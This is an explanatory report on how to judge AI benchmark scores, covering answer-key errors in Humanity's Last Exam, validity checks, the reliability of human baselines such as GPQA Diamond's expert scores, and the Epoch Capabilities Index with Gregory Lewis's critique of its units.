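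Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as released, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in marking, so these figures don't mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong. One disputed question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it. The question asked what share of the draft the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was below 100%, because chips introduce small rounding differences. Alibaba's reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, though an engineer could defend the original answer.

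Scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 points on the corrected edition. The order of the seven models in the published results hardly changed overall, but it changed more on the questions whose wording or answer the team had revised. On those, GPT-5.2 rose from third place with 14% to first with 52%. Alibaba makes some of the models it tested, and its team used AI models' answers to help find suspect questions. This could have biased the corrections towards what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions.

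The largest correction concerns physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), academic physicists reviewed the questions, reference solutions and models' responses. After they corrected or removed faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the exam's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of the rise may come from the removals, since the second figure covers only the questions they kept. Even so, the physicists traced most of the answers marked wrong that they examined to faults in the test or the marking.

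How much errors in the answer key matter depends on the decision. A ministry that only wants to rank models can probably tolerate them, since they lower every model's score, although correcting them might erase a lead of a few points. A regulator who needs to know a model's absolute level of ability can't ignore them, because if 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect solver would score only about 85%.

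The filter and the incorrect answer keys lower scores, so a low score on this exam was not good evidence that models were weak. A high score is stronger evidence of capability, unless the questions leaked into the training data.

The organisers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition. They have also used it to replace some easy questions with harder ones from their private set, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. A model that scores lower on a later edition may have faced harder questions.

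### Checking a test against its purpose

According to the *Nature* paper, a high score on the exam would show expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers and up-to-date knowledge of science, but it "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The paper describes the exam as a test of structured problems, not open-ended research or creativity. This is a fair account of the limits, although the term "expert-level" assumes a human score that the paper doesn't have.

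Test makers are often not explicit about what their tests measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78% came with a definition of the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence that the test measured that ability, and 32% included a comparison with people. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well on how to classify it.

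Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks. They also work as a checklist for someone who has to judge a finished one. Humanity's Last Exam does well on some and badly on others:

| Recommendation | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- |
| Define the ability | Fairly clear, but one score mixes knowledge with reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Partly; an AI model marks the answers and can misjudge them |
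| Use representative questions | No; contributors chose the topics and a filter removed what models could answer |
| State the limits of reused questions | Hardly applies, because contributors wrote new questions |
| Prepare for contamination | Yes, with a private set |
| Report statistical uncertainty | Yes; GPT-5's score is 25.3%, plus or minus 1.7 points |
| Analyse models' errors | Partly; outsiders later found that many "errors" were faults in the test |
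| Justify the link to the ability | Partly; the paper states limits but doesn't compare scores with scientific work |

The exam handles uncertainty better than most benchmarks in the review. Its biggest weakness is the choice of questions, which better statistics can't fix. The 1.7-point margin covers only sampling error, not the effects of the filter or wrong answer keys. In Alibaba's results, correcting the questions moved scores by several times that margin.

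A benchmark can also pass most of these checks and still be poor evidence for a broad claim. Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and find it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They are less satisfied with it as evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic. So the checklist has to be applied with a particular claim in mind.

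### "This model has expert-level scientific ability"

*Measurement to Meaning* judges each claim about a model separately. In a brief for policymakers, Stanford HAI applies this approach to GPQA, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. It finds that a good score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three subjects. The claim that a model can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences needs more evidence, such as results on open-ended questions and in other fields. A good score largely fails to support a claim of general reasoning ability. Stanford HAI acknowledges that these are judgments, but readers can see what evidence is missing in each case.

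The same method applies to the claim that Claude Opus 5.5 has expert-level scientific ability, based on its 68% score on HLE-Diamond. Scientific ability is a construct, which can't be measured directly, so the score has to serve as a proxy for it. The brief lists five kinds of validity to check.

Content validity depends on whether the test covers all the important parts of the ability. Scientists choose problems, design experiments, notice when data look wrong and persuade colleagues. The exam excludes open-ended work, so it leaves out nearly all of this. It also leaves out much of what a scientist knows about their own limits. The original exam asked models how confident they were in each answer, and GPT-5's calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence differs from actual accuracy, was 50%, a level that would be dangerous in a human expert.

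A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an accepted measure of the same thing. No such measure of scientific ability exists for AI models, but other tests offer a partial check. Artificial Analysis also runs Terminal-Bench-Science, in which AI agents carry out research tasks on a computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, is far behind the leaders on both tests, with 37% on HLE-Diamond and 34% on the research tasks. The order of the top two differs, though, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 68% to 64% on HLE-Diamond but behind it by 59% to 63% on the research tasks. Three models are too few to establish much, but these results suggest that HLE-Diamond is better at detecting large differences in scientific usefulness than small ones.

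To assess construct validity, the evaluator asks whether something other than scientific ability could explain the score. Recall of obscure facts could explain part of it, since half of HLE-Diamond tests knowledge. A model with a very good memory and mediocre judgment could do well on that half. Leaked questions could also explain the score.

External validity is whether the result holds in other settings. The exam's questions are in English, so a health ministry in Thailand would learn little from it about how a model handles doctors' questions in Thai. Success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when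 they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and close variants of the same task. Most of the wrong answers involved images, so the problem may matter less for a chemist working from text than for one reading gels and spectra.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score, including who gets hurt if they misread it. If a hospital takes "expert-level scientific ability" literally and lets the model interpret patients' test results without a doctor, its mistakes can harm those patients. A misreading matters less if the score only leads a regulator to examine the model more closely, because it then wastes some staff time.

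The evidence supports the claim that in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered about two thirds of 1,000 difficult academic questions with short, checkable answers. Almost none of it supports the broader original sentence, and without a human baseline, none of it supports the word "expert-level". The result is still impressive, and it would be a good reason to find out what the model can do in a laboratory.

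Stanford HAI recommends that the law require developers to state, before they deploy AI in critical areas such as healthcare, which claims their evaluations support and why the evidence is valid. A regulator with that power could ask a developer either to withdraw a broad claim about scientific ability or to show results from real scientific work. The regulator wouldn't have to decide what scientific ability is.

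## Checking the human baseline

Before anyone can call a model "expert-level", someone has to test experts. Humanity's Last Exam reports no such result, but many other benchmarks come with a human score. Charts often show this score as a flat line that the models approach and then cross. The line is often less reliable than the models' scores, though it looks just as reliable. Testing people takes recruitment, money and supervision, so one team usually does it once and others reuse the figure for years.

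*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines against a checklist drawn from research on measurement. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support robust comparisons between models and humans, although claims of "super-human" performance are common.

Studies in which people rate model-written texts have similar problems. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checked papers from computational linguistics conferences and found that 15% omitted the sample size and 23% omitted the number of raters. None used a power analysis, the standard way to work out how large a sample needs to be. Readers need the same basic facts about raters as about people who sit a test, even though the tasks differ.

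An official who sees a human baseline should find out who the people were and how many took part, how the researchers recruited and paid them, how long they had, and which tools they could use. It also matters whether they saw the same questions as the model, and whether the figure is an average, a best score or a team's score.

### Who took the test

The usual expert figure for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, is 89.8%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected human scores to place groups of people on a capability index, lists this figure as an estimate by the test's authors. GPT-4o's score of 88.0%, reported in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), is 1.8 points below that estimate. The lab's other human score for MMLU is 34.5%, from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

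MATH, a set of competition problems, has two well-known human scores: 40% from a single doctoral student in computer science, and 90% from a single three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o scored 60.3%, about 20 points ahead of the student and 30 points behind the medallist. The human scores give a rough idea of how hard the problems are, but one person's result can't show how much scores vary among doctoral students or among medallists. The lab also uses both human scores as baselines for the hardest level of MATH, although they come from problems at all levels.

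Small panels are common. The lab lists nine people for one common-sense test and three volunteers for a test of visual reasoning. Three people may be enough if the task is so easy that everyone gets a perfect score, as these volunteers did, but that is too few for a hard test, where one very weak or very strong participant can move the average a lot.

*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) shows that a thorough human baseline is possible. Researchers recruited 300 senior medical students in the Chinese province of Shandong, all of whom had completed formal psychiatry training and did not know how the models had performed. They randomly assigned the students questions from the same 1,737 that the models answered and collected six answers to each question, more than 10,000 in total. But a model that beats this baseline has only beaten medical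 students, and a hospital would still need to know how psychiatrists perform.

### "Superhuman" scores before 2023

Claims that models outperform people are older than today's chatbots. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined such claims about natural language understanding (NLU) in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* Their main example was SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. The human baseline had fallen to eighth place on its leaderboard, and the best systems beat it on six of the ten.

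The models answered every question, but on almost all of the tasks people answered only a small part of the test. On six tasks they answered 100 randomly chosen questions, which for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, was 3% of the test. A random sample doesn't favor either side, but with only 100 questions, the human score of 89.0% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than the best system's lead of 3.4 points.

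The human scores also measured different things on different tasks. On most, the researchers combined several people's answers by majority vote, which usually cancels out individual mistakes. On a task about word meanings, they averaged individual scores instead. SQuAD 1.1, a separate reading test, compared one worker's answer with other workers' answers, so a person could lose a mark for highlighting a slightly different part of the right sentence.

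Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was undisclosed for one task. The lowest rate was for ReCoRD, a reading task on which the best system beat people by 4.7 points. Declerck and colleagues suggest low pay as one possible reason for the gap, because badly paid workers have little reason to read carefully.

Some answer keys were wrong, so careful readers lost marks. One passage explained that shower gel cleans hair about as well as shampoo. The question was whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer marked correct was "yes". A person who understood the passage would be marked wrong, but a system could still match the key by picking up statistical patterns in the data.

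Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman ability in these models. They also found no good evidence for the opposite claim, since nobody had run the comparison properly. A flaw in the human score makes the gap uncertain, but it doesn't show that people are ahead.

The models they discussed are long out of date, but human scores still often come from a different test. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, takes nearly all its human figures from earlier studies. In its visual recognition task, the new pictures are probably easier than the photographs the original participants saw. People would probably score higher on the new version than the baseline, so the comparison overstates the agents' performance relative to people. The researchers disclose this for each task and plan to collect human data on their own versions.

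### Averages, best scores and teams

The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a hidden rule, listed human performance as 100%. This means that at least two people had solved each puzzle, or part of it, out of the nine or ten who usually tried it. It does not mean that people typically solve every puzzle, as most readers would assume.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online post, estimated the average human score from a chart in the benchmark's technical report. An average of about 4.8 people had solved each puzzle in the set used to rank models, which puts the average person's score at 53% or lower. Gemini Deep Think, a Google system, later scored 85%, which is 15 points below the 100% figure and at least 32 points above the estimated human average.

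Even the average may understate what these people could do. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, on top of a fee of $115 to $150 for attending, so the best way to earn more was to skip the hard puzzles. This design suited its purpose, which was to find out whether anyone could solve a given puzzle, but it is a poor way to measure how well people do when they try their hardest on every one.

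A team's score can be just as easy to misread. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a human score of 35%. That score counts every problem that at least one of several teams solved in four and a half hours with internet access, so a typical team would have scored less. The participants, about 40 in total, were all outstanding undergraduates or subject specialists.

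The right figure depends on the decision. A health ministry that wants to know whether a model's advice is as good as an ordinary doctor's needs the average score of ordinary doctors. If the ministry would otherwise send difficult cases to a panel of specialists, it needs the panel's score. The best individual score can help show whether a model can do something no single person can. But that score depends on how many people took the test, because the best of 100 will usually beat the best of five.

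### Three expert scores for GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a multiple-choice science test of 448 questions, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. GPQA Diamond is a selection of 198 of them. In the original study, specialists who had or were working towards doctorates in the relevant fields scored 81.2% on Diamond. OpenAI later recruited experts with PhDs, who scored 69.7%.

A model that scores 75% would trail the original experts by 6.2 points and lead OpenAI's experts by 5.3. The questions and the model are the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes entirely from the human baseline.

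In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o1 was the first to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond. The model scored 77.3%, compared with 69.7% for the experts OpenAI tested and 81.2% for the benchmark's original experts. If a law had required extra safety tests once a model "matched experts on GPQA Diamond", o1 would have needed them under OpenAI's baseline but not under the original one. OpenAI cautioned that the result didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. The model's scores also differed widely between subjects, with 92.8% in physics but only 64.7% in chemistry.

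Sources still use different baselines. According to R&D World, Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* compares models with the 81.2% figure. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) puts the expert baseline at 70%. Artificial Analysis describes GPQA Diamond as questions on which experts score 65%, but that figure is for the full set of questions, not the 198 in Diamond.

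| Expert score | Where it comes from | Gap for a model at 75% | Gap for a model at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 81.2% | Experts in the original study | 6.2 | −13.8 |
| 69.7% | Experts recruited by OpenAI | −5.3 | −25.3 |
| 65% | Experts on the full set | −10.0 | −30.0 |

The last column is close to the situation in late 2026. In September 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed a top score of 95.45% on its *GPQA Diamond* results page and had stopped running the test on new models because it was saturated. The best models now score higher than experts on these questions by all three baselines, but a reported lead of "25 points" is still measured against one particular group of people.

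### How selecting questions changes the human score

Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that models could answer during its construction, which lowered the models' scores. GPQA Diamond instead includes questions based on how people did on them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes these as questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

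The effect is easiest to see in the scores of the non-experts, who were skilled people from other fields. They spent over 30 minutes per question on average, with access to the web. They scored 34% on the full set but only 21.9% on Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Their Diamond score was below chance because the filter had removed many of the questions they got right, including some they had guessed.

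The same filter raises the experts' score, partly for a good reason and partly by luck. Suppose any expert has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 easier questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of 500 harder ones. The average expert scores 65%. Two experts whose mistakes are unrelated answer all 1,000 questions, and the test makers keep only those that both got right. They would keep about 320 of the easier questions (500 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 125 of the harder ones (500 × 0.5 × 0.5).

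These two experts' recorded score on the 445 surviving questions is 100%, but an equally good new expert would score about 72%. The rise from 65% to 72% is real, because the surviving questions are easier for experts. The other 28 points come from the filter, which kept the questions these two happened to answer correctly.

If GPQA Diamond had followed the selection rule exactly as described, its experts would also have scored 100%. Their published score of 81.2% suggests that the set includes some questions that an expert first got wrong, so the bias is probably smaller than in the invented example, though it still likely raises the score. Selection also makes expertise look more important than it was on the full set, where experts led non-experts by 31 points, compared with 59 points on Diamond.

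The remedy is to give the finished test to new experts who had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI's recruits seem to meet this condition, and they scored 11.5 points lower than the original experts, which would be expected if selection had inflated the original figure. But OpenAI did not state how many experts it recruited, what it paid them, how long they had or which tools they could use, so they may have scored lower because they were rushed. A company that wants to announce that its model has outscored experts also has no commercial reason to push the experts to do their best. Since neither figure is clearly right, a report to a regulator should give both.

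### Sampling error in the gap

Even with the right experts and the right questions, a short test gives an imprecise result. If a model scores 75% on 198 questions, the standard error (the typical error due to which questions were drawn) is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 198), or about 3.1 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 6 points, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy between 69% and 81% on questions of this kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, found a similar standard error of 3.2 points when it scored Claude Opus 4.1 at 73.2% on GPQA Diamond.

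The experts' score also has a margin of error, which adds to the uncertainty in the gap. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If one expert answered each of the 198 questions, the original baseline has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the standard error of the gap is √(3.1² + 2.8²), or about 4.2 points. The 6.2-point gap then has a 95% margin of about 8 points, and the 5.3-point lead over OpenAI's experts has a margin of about 9. Both differences are within their margins, so the model and the experts could be equally good.

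With this design, a test would need about 340 questions before a 6.2-point gap could be distinguished from zero. Running the model several times on each question is cheaper than adding questions and helps a little, because it averages out variation in the model's answers, but it can't make up for having too few questions. NIST shows on GPQA Diamond that two models can differ clearly on a test's fixed questions without differing clearly on the wider set of similar questions.

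More questions wouldn't reconcile the two groups of experts, however. Their scores differ by 11.5 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 8 points for that comparison under the same assumption. The difference more likely comes from which questions were selected, who the experts were or the conditions they worked under.

A human baseline needs enough people as well as enough questions, because experts differ from each other. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the invented example of 15 specialists who average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model scoring 70% would beat that average by eight points but still fall within the interval. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises that human baselines should themselves be statistically robust.

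Model scores are usually better checked than human baselines. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own results and found no significant differences. Anyone with access to a model can repeat its test, but an outsider can't easily retest the same experts.

### Fair conditions for both sides

A comparison can be unfair to people or to models, and critics of AI claims tend to look only for unfairness to people. A model may have web search, a calculator and hundreds of attempts, while an expert works alone from memory under a time limit. Experts normally look things up, ask colleagues and return to a problem the next day, so testing them without these options measures only part of what they can do.

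The number of attempts alone can change the result a lot. On AIME, the school mathematics competition, OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83% with 64 attempts and a vote among the answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. A score from a vote among 64 attempts is more comparable to a team's score than to one pupil's.

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under the same rules as the human contestants. It had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 solutions to each. The model scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model's ranking therefore depended on the submission limit, and no human contestant could have made much use of the higher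 limit.

The result under contest rules better shows whether the model was as good as the contestants. For a regulator worried about misuse, the other result matters more, because an attacker wouldn't follow those rules.

Comparing a weakly elicited model with well-paid experts who have the internet and a full day is unfair to the model and can make it look safer than it is. When the decision is about safety, this can be the more dangerous mistake. A badly run human baseline leads to the opposite error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that if experts have too little time or motivation, their score will be too low and the model will look riskier than it is.

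The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators comparing models to always mark answers in the same way, but to decide whether to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. The same advice works for comparisons with people, where there are at least two reasonable ways to set the conditions. Evaluators who want to compare ability can give both sides the same questions, references and number of attempts. If they want to inform a practical decision, they can instead give each side what it would really have. In a hospital, that might mean a model with access to medical databases and a doctor with textbooks, a colleague to consult and 20 minutes per patient.

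The same rules can create unequal conditions for people and models. An hour is little time for a chemist to read ten papers, but far more than a model needs. Internet access helps an expert check facts, but it may also let a model find the test's answer key. Some evaluators could match costs instead. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 solved about 53% of the puzzles, roughly the estimated human average, at $1.90 per puzzle, which is less than the $5 that human participants received for each puzzle they solved. Readers need to know which conditions the evaluator matched, because changing them can change whether the model beats the experts.

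### What developers should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns most of these questions into requirements for the reports that developers publish with their models. It has two levels, a minimum and full credit:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Number and qualifications, including field of expertise | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
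| Scores | A suitable summary, such as an average | The margin of error, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, time actually spent, and any problems |

The developer has to include these details even if someone else ran the human test. Otherwise, readers would have to trace an old figure through several papers to find out who the "experts" were. OpenAI's 2024 announcement about GPQA Diamond would not have met the minimum, since it gave the experts' qualifications but not their number, time or resources. (The standard came out a year later, and only for chemical and biological tests.)

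A developer with no human baseline has to explain why. A comparison might be illegal, dangerous or too expensive, or models might already be so far ahead of humans that it would be uninformative. The developer must also offer another way to interpret the score. One option is to ask a panel of specialists to agree on which scores would be worrying. Another is to compare the new model with existing ones, but the standard warns that if each model only has to look similar to the last, small steps can add up to a dangerous level of capability without any single comparison looking alarming.

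Developers were some way from meeting the standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three spring 2025 reports from leading developers. Each included several of the recommended details about its tests, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. Each developer disclosed things that others left out, so they could improve a lot by copying each other.

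The standard grades how a baseline is reported, not how good it is, so a developer could earn full credit for testing three tired students as long as it described them accurately. A regulator would still have to decide whether they are the right comparison. Declerck and colleagues recommend that researchers also publish each person's individual answers, with details about the participants. The regulator could then calculate the average, the best score or a majority vote itself, and leave out anyone whose qualifications don't fit the decision.

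## Placing models and people on one scale

Even when everyone trusts the human baseline, a ten-point gap on a benchmark can reflect a small or a large difference in ability. Suppose one model improves from 40% to 50% on a test and another improves from 80% to 90%. The first model's errors fall from 60 to 50 per hundred questions, while the second's fall by half, from 20 to 10. Which model gained more ability depends on how hard the newly solved questions are. A minor upgrade might be enough to gain ten points if those questions are only slightly harder than ones the model could already answer, but the same gain could take years if they are research problems.

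The practical value of ten points also varies by task. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of an autopilot, which is useless unless it is right almost all the time, so most of its value may lie in the last fraction of a percent. By contrast, a system that made scientific breakthroughs in even a few percent of its attempts would already be transformative, and a higher success rate would matter less.

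Points on different tests are even harder to compare. This is a problem when combining them, as a proposed European formula for classifying models does with weighted benchmark scores. Researchers have mainly tried to get around this either by estimating a single ability score from many benchmarks or by measuring each task by the time it takes people.

### How the Rosetta Stone model works

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can compare pupils who sat different exams by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, apply much the same idea to whole benchmarks. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. But the benchmarks have enough models in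 common to link models that were never tested on the same one. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results connect A with C.

Each AI model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. The formula for the expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

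This gives an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models far below that level score close to zero, and models far above it score close to 100%. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

The data don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the choice changes the numbers but not the relative size of the gaps. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios of scores are meaningless, and these ECI scores don't show that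 GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, so its expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.97)), or 72%. On WeirdML, its expected score is only 59%.

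Running the formula backwards converts percentage points into ECI points:

| Improvement in score | ECI points on WeirdML | ECI points on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 50% | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 80% to 90% | 10.1 | 3.9 |

A ten-point improvement can therefore correspond to about 2 to 10 ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 ECI points and almost 14 months apart. At that pace, the smallest step in the table represents a little over a month of progress and the largest about seven months.

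Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scores predict results outside the data they used. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the single benchmarks with enough data. The measured pace of progress also stayed fairly stable when they dropped benchmarks at random.

### What one number leaves out

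The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. They cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern, in which strong coding is combined with weak vision and mathematics. Its author called this pattern "Claudiness", and it is common among Anthropic's Claude models.

Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On an index built only from software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A ministry that needed a coding tool could pick the weaker model for that job if it looked only at the overall index.

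Small differences may also be noise. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, each with an interval about six points wide, so their order is uncertain. Because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in, a model's score can also change after the model is released. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's comparison and 166 in the October 2026 newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, by Mantell and Stewart. A rule that applies "at an ECI of 165" would therefore have to specify the edition of the index.

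### Lewis's argument against equal steps

Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that, in theory, a 10-point jump on the ECI should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. In his August 2026 essay, Gregory Lewis accepts that the ECI can roughly rank models, but argues that neither it nor any other measure of general AI capability has equal units.

Equal units matter because people use these measures to claim that progress is speeding up or that a new model is a big leap. Such claims need an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount of what is being measured, just as one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Lewis points out that a test score measures capability only if it reflects some trait, such as a talent for answering maths questions, and that trait matches what people care about, such as being good at mathematics.

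A ranking can be right even when the links are loose, because someone who scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths. Measuring the size of a difference requires both links to be nearly exact. This is true of sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. The links are looser in football. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but no unit measures how much better.

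In the ECI, the relative size of the steps depends on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well. On the S-curve, raising a score from 80% to 90% takes twice as much capability as raising it from 40% to 50%, but on the straight line the two steps are equal. So the data don't show whether the first improvement is bigger than the second.

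Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because another curve would leave the broad picture much the same. He worries more that people design benchmarks around the models available at the time. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when developers started building reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But test makers were also releasing many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited those models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from a change in the tests. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if models really had started improving faster and the index had measured this correctly.

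Better statistics would solve only part of the problem. If every benchmark had the same slope, one step up the scale would multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test. But this would make the steps equal only as measures of benchmark performance. Lewis makes a similar objection to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

### How far the objection goes

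Most decisions don't need a perfect unit of capability. Epoch AI allows for this, saying in its FAQ that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. An official can use the index to predict a specific outcome and check whether the prediction holds, without deciding what a unit of capability is.

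People can also compare large differences without an exact unit. Lewis himself observes that the United States and North Korea differ much more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, about 24 ECI points, was surely larger than the one from GPT-5.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, less than one point.

This reply is weaker when a claim concerns the rate of progress. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It cited about twice the earlier progress on the ECI. The real acceleration is smaller if a point near the top of the ECI represents less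 progress than a point lower down, and larger if it represents more.

Outsiders can't easily settle this from METR's other evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A legislator who hears that progress has doubled should ask whether that holds on a different set of tests and under a different assumed curve.

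### Adding people to the scale

An index of AI models has no human reference point, so a reader can't tell whether 2.65 is a lot. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to supply one by treating groups of people as if they were additional models. It entered the human scores it had collected into the Rosetta Stone data and calculated everyone's position again. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, came out at 2.81. (It had 2.65 in the original paper, which used different data.)

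| Group | Position | Gap to GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average people | 0.55 | −2.26 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | −1.27 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | −0.27 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 0.16 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | 1.72 |

By this measure, GPT-5 was slightly ahead of individual experts and slightly behind a committee of them. The groups fall in the order most people would expect, but the evidence for their exact positions is limited because most groups have only two to four scores. The domain experts have three: the two conflicting baselines for GPQA Diamond and the estimate in the MMLU paper. The committee's position draws on FrontierMath and on a finance benchmark whose "score" is how often experts agreed with each other.

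The level for top performers is based on two scores, one from the Olympiad medallist who took the MATH problems and one from the top player of GeoBench, a test of recognising countries from images. The lab forecasts that models will reach this level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, which is narrow for a target that depends on two people.

For these results, the lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple reasoning that people find easy. When it included them, average people ranked above both domain experts and skilled generalists.

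This happened because the scale measures a test's difficulty by how hard it is for AI models. Many of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests that models used to fail, so the calculation gave those people high capability estimates. The experts' scores came mostly from hard science tests, on which even good experts lose marks. The effect is large on ARC-AGI, where the lab lists a score of 77% for average people. Using Epoch AI's figures for the benchmark, that score corresponds to an ECI of about 151, slightly above GPT-5. On MMLU, though, average people scored far below even GPT-4o.

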